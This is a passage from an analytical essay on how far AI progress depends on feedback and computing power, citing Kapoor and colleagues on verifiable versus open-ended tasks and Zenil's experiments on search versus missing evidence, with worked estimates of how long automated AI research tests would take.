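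Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. This is roughly what one would expect if progress depends on feedback. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, so it may not apply to open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues also think that even very capable AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt, a limit separate from any on the technology.

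However, the difference between the two kinds of task isn't permanent. Someone who runs a business gets no proof that a decision was correct, but does find out whether customers come back. An AI system could learn from the same signal. Because the signal is so noisy, though, learning as much in a day as a chess program does would take many more customers than the chess program needs opponents.

### Missing facts and slow answers

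Zenil usefully distinguishes two reasons a search for an explanation can fail. Calling both a lack of information hides the difference between them. The right explanation may be too long or slow to find with the available computing power, or several explanations within reach may fit the evidence equally well. More computing power can solve the first problem, but only new evidence can solve the second.

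Another of Zenil's experiments illustrates the first problem. A program received only 16 digits of each hidden sequence. As the experiment let it search longer rules, its predictions of the next 64 digits improved, reaching 75% correct. A small neural network trained on the same 16 digits got 54%. The comparison favors the program, because the list of rules it searched always included the correct one, and the network had no such list. But the program's own improvement came entirely from more searching, since it received no new digits.

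AI research is similar to this case in many ways. The code, the text and the random numbers involved determine whether a new training method reduces a model's errors on a given collection of text. A training run calculates the answer without new information from the outside world. An AI system could therefore use computing power alone to answer many questions about how to build its successor, much as AlphaZero learned chess.

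The calculation can take a very long time, though. In the earlier example, where 1 proposal in 1,000 was an improvement, 5,000 tests were enough to find one almost every time. That many tests take 83 minutes at one second each, but 96 years if each is a training run that occupies all of a company's chips for a week. Researchers avoid this by trying ideas on small models first and running many trials at once, although an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Better proposals also reduce the number of tests needed, so the delay depends partly on how good the AI already is.

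Computing power can't replace the trial of the new treatment. If liver damage takes two years to appear, the trial has to last two years, whoever designs it. A better designer can still choose a trial that settles more questions at once. In Zenil's experiment with hidden rules, the program that chose which digits to see needed about five on average, compared with about seven for the program that received digits at random.
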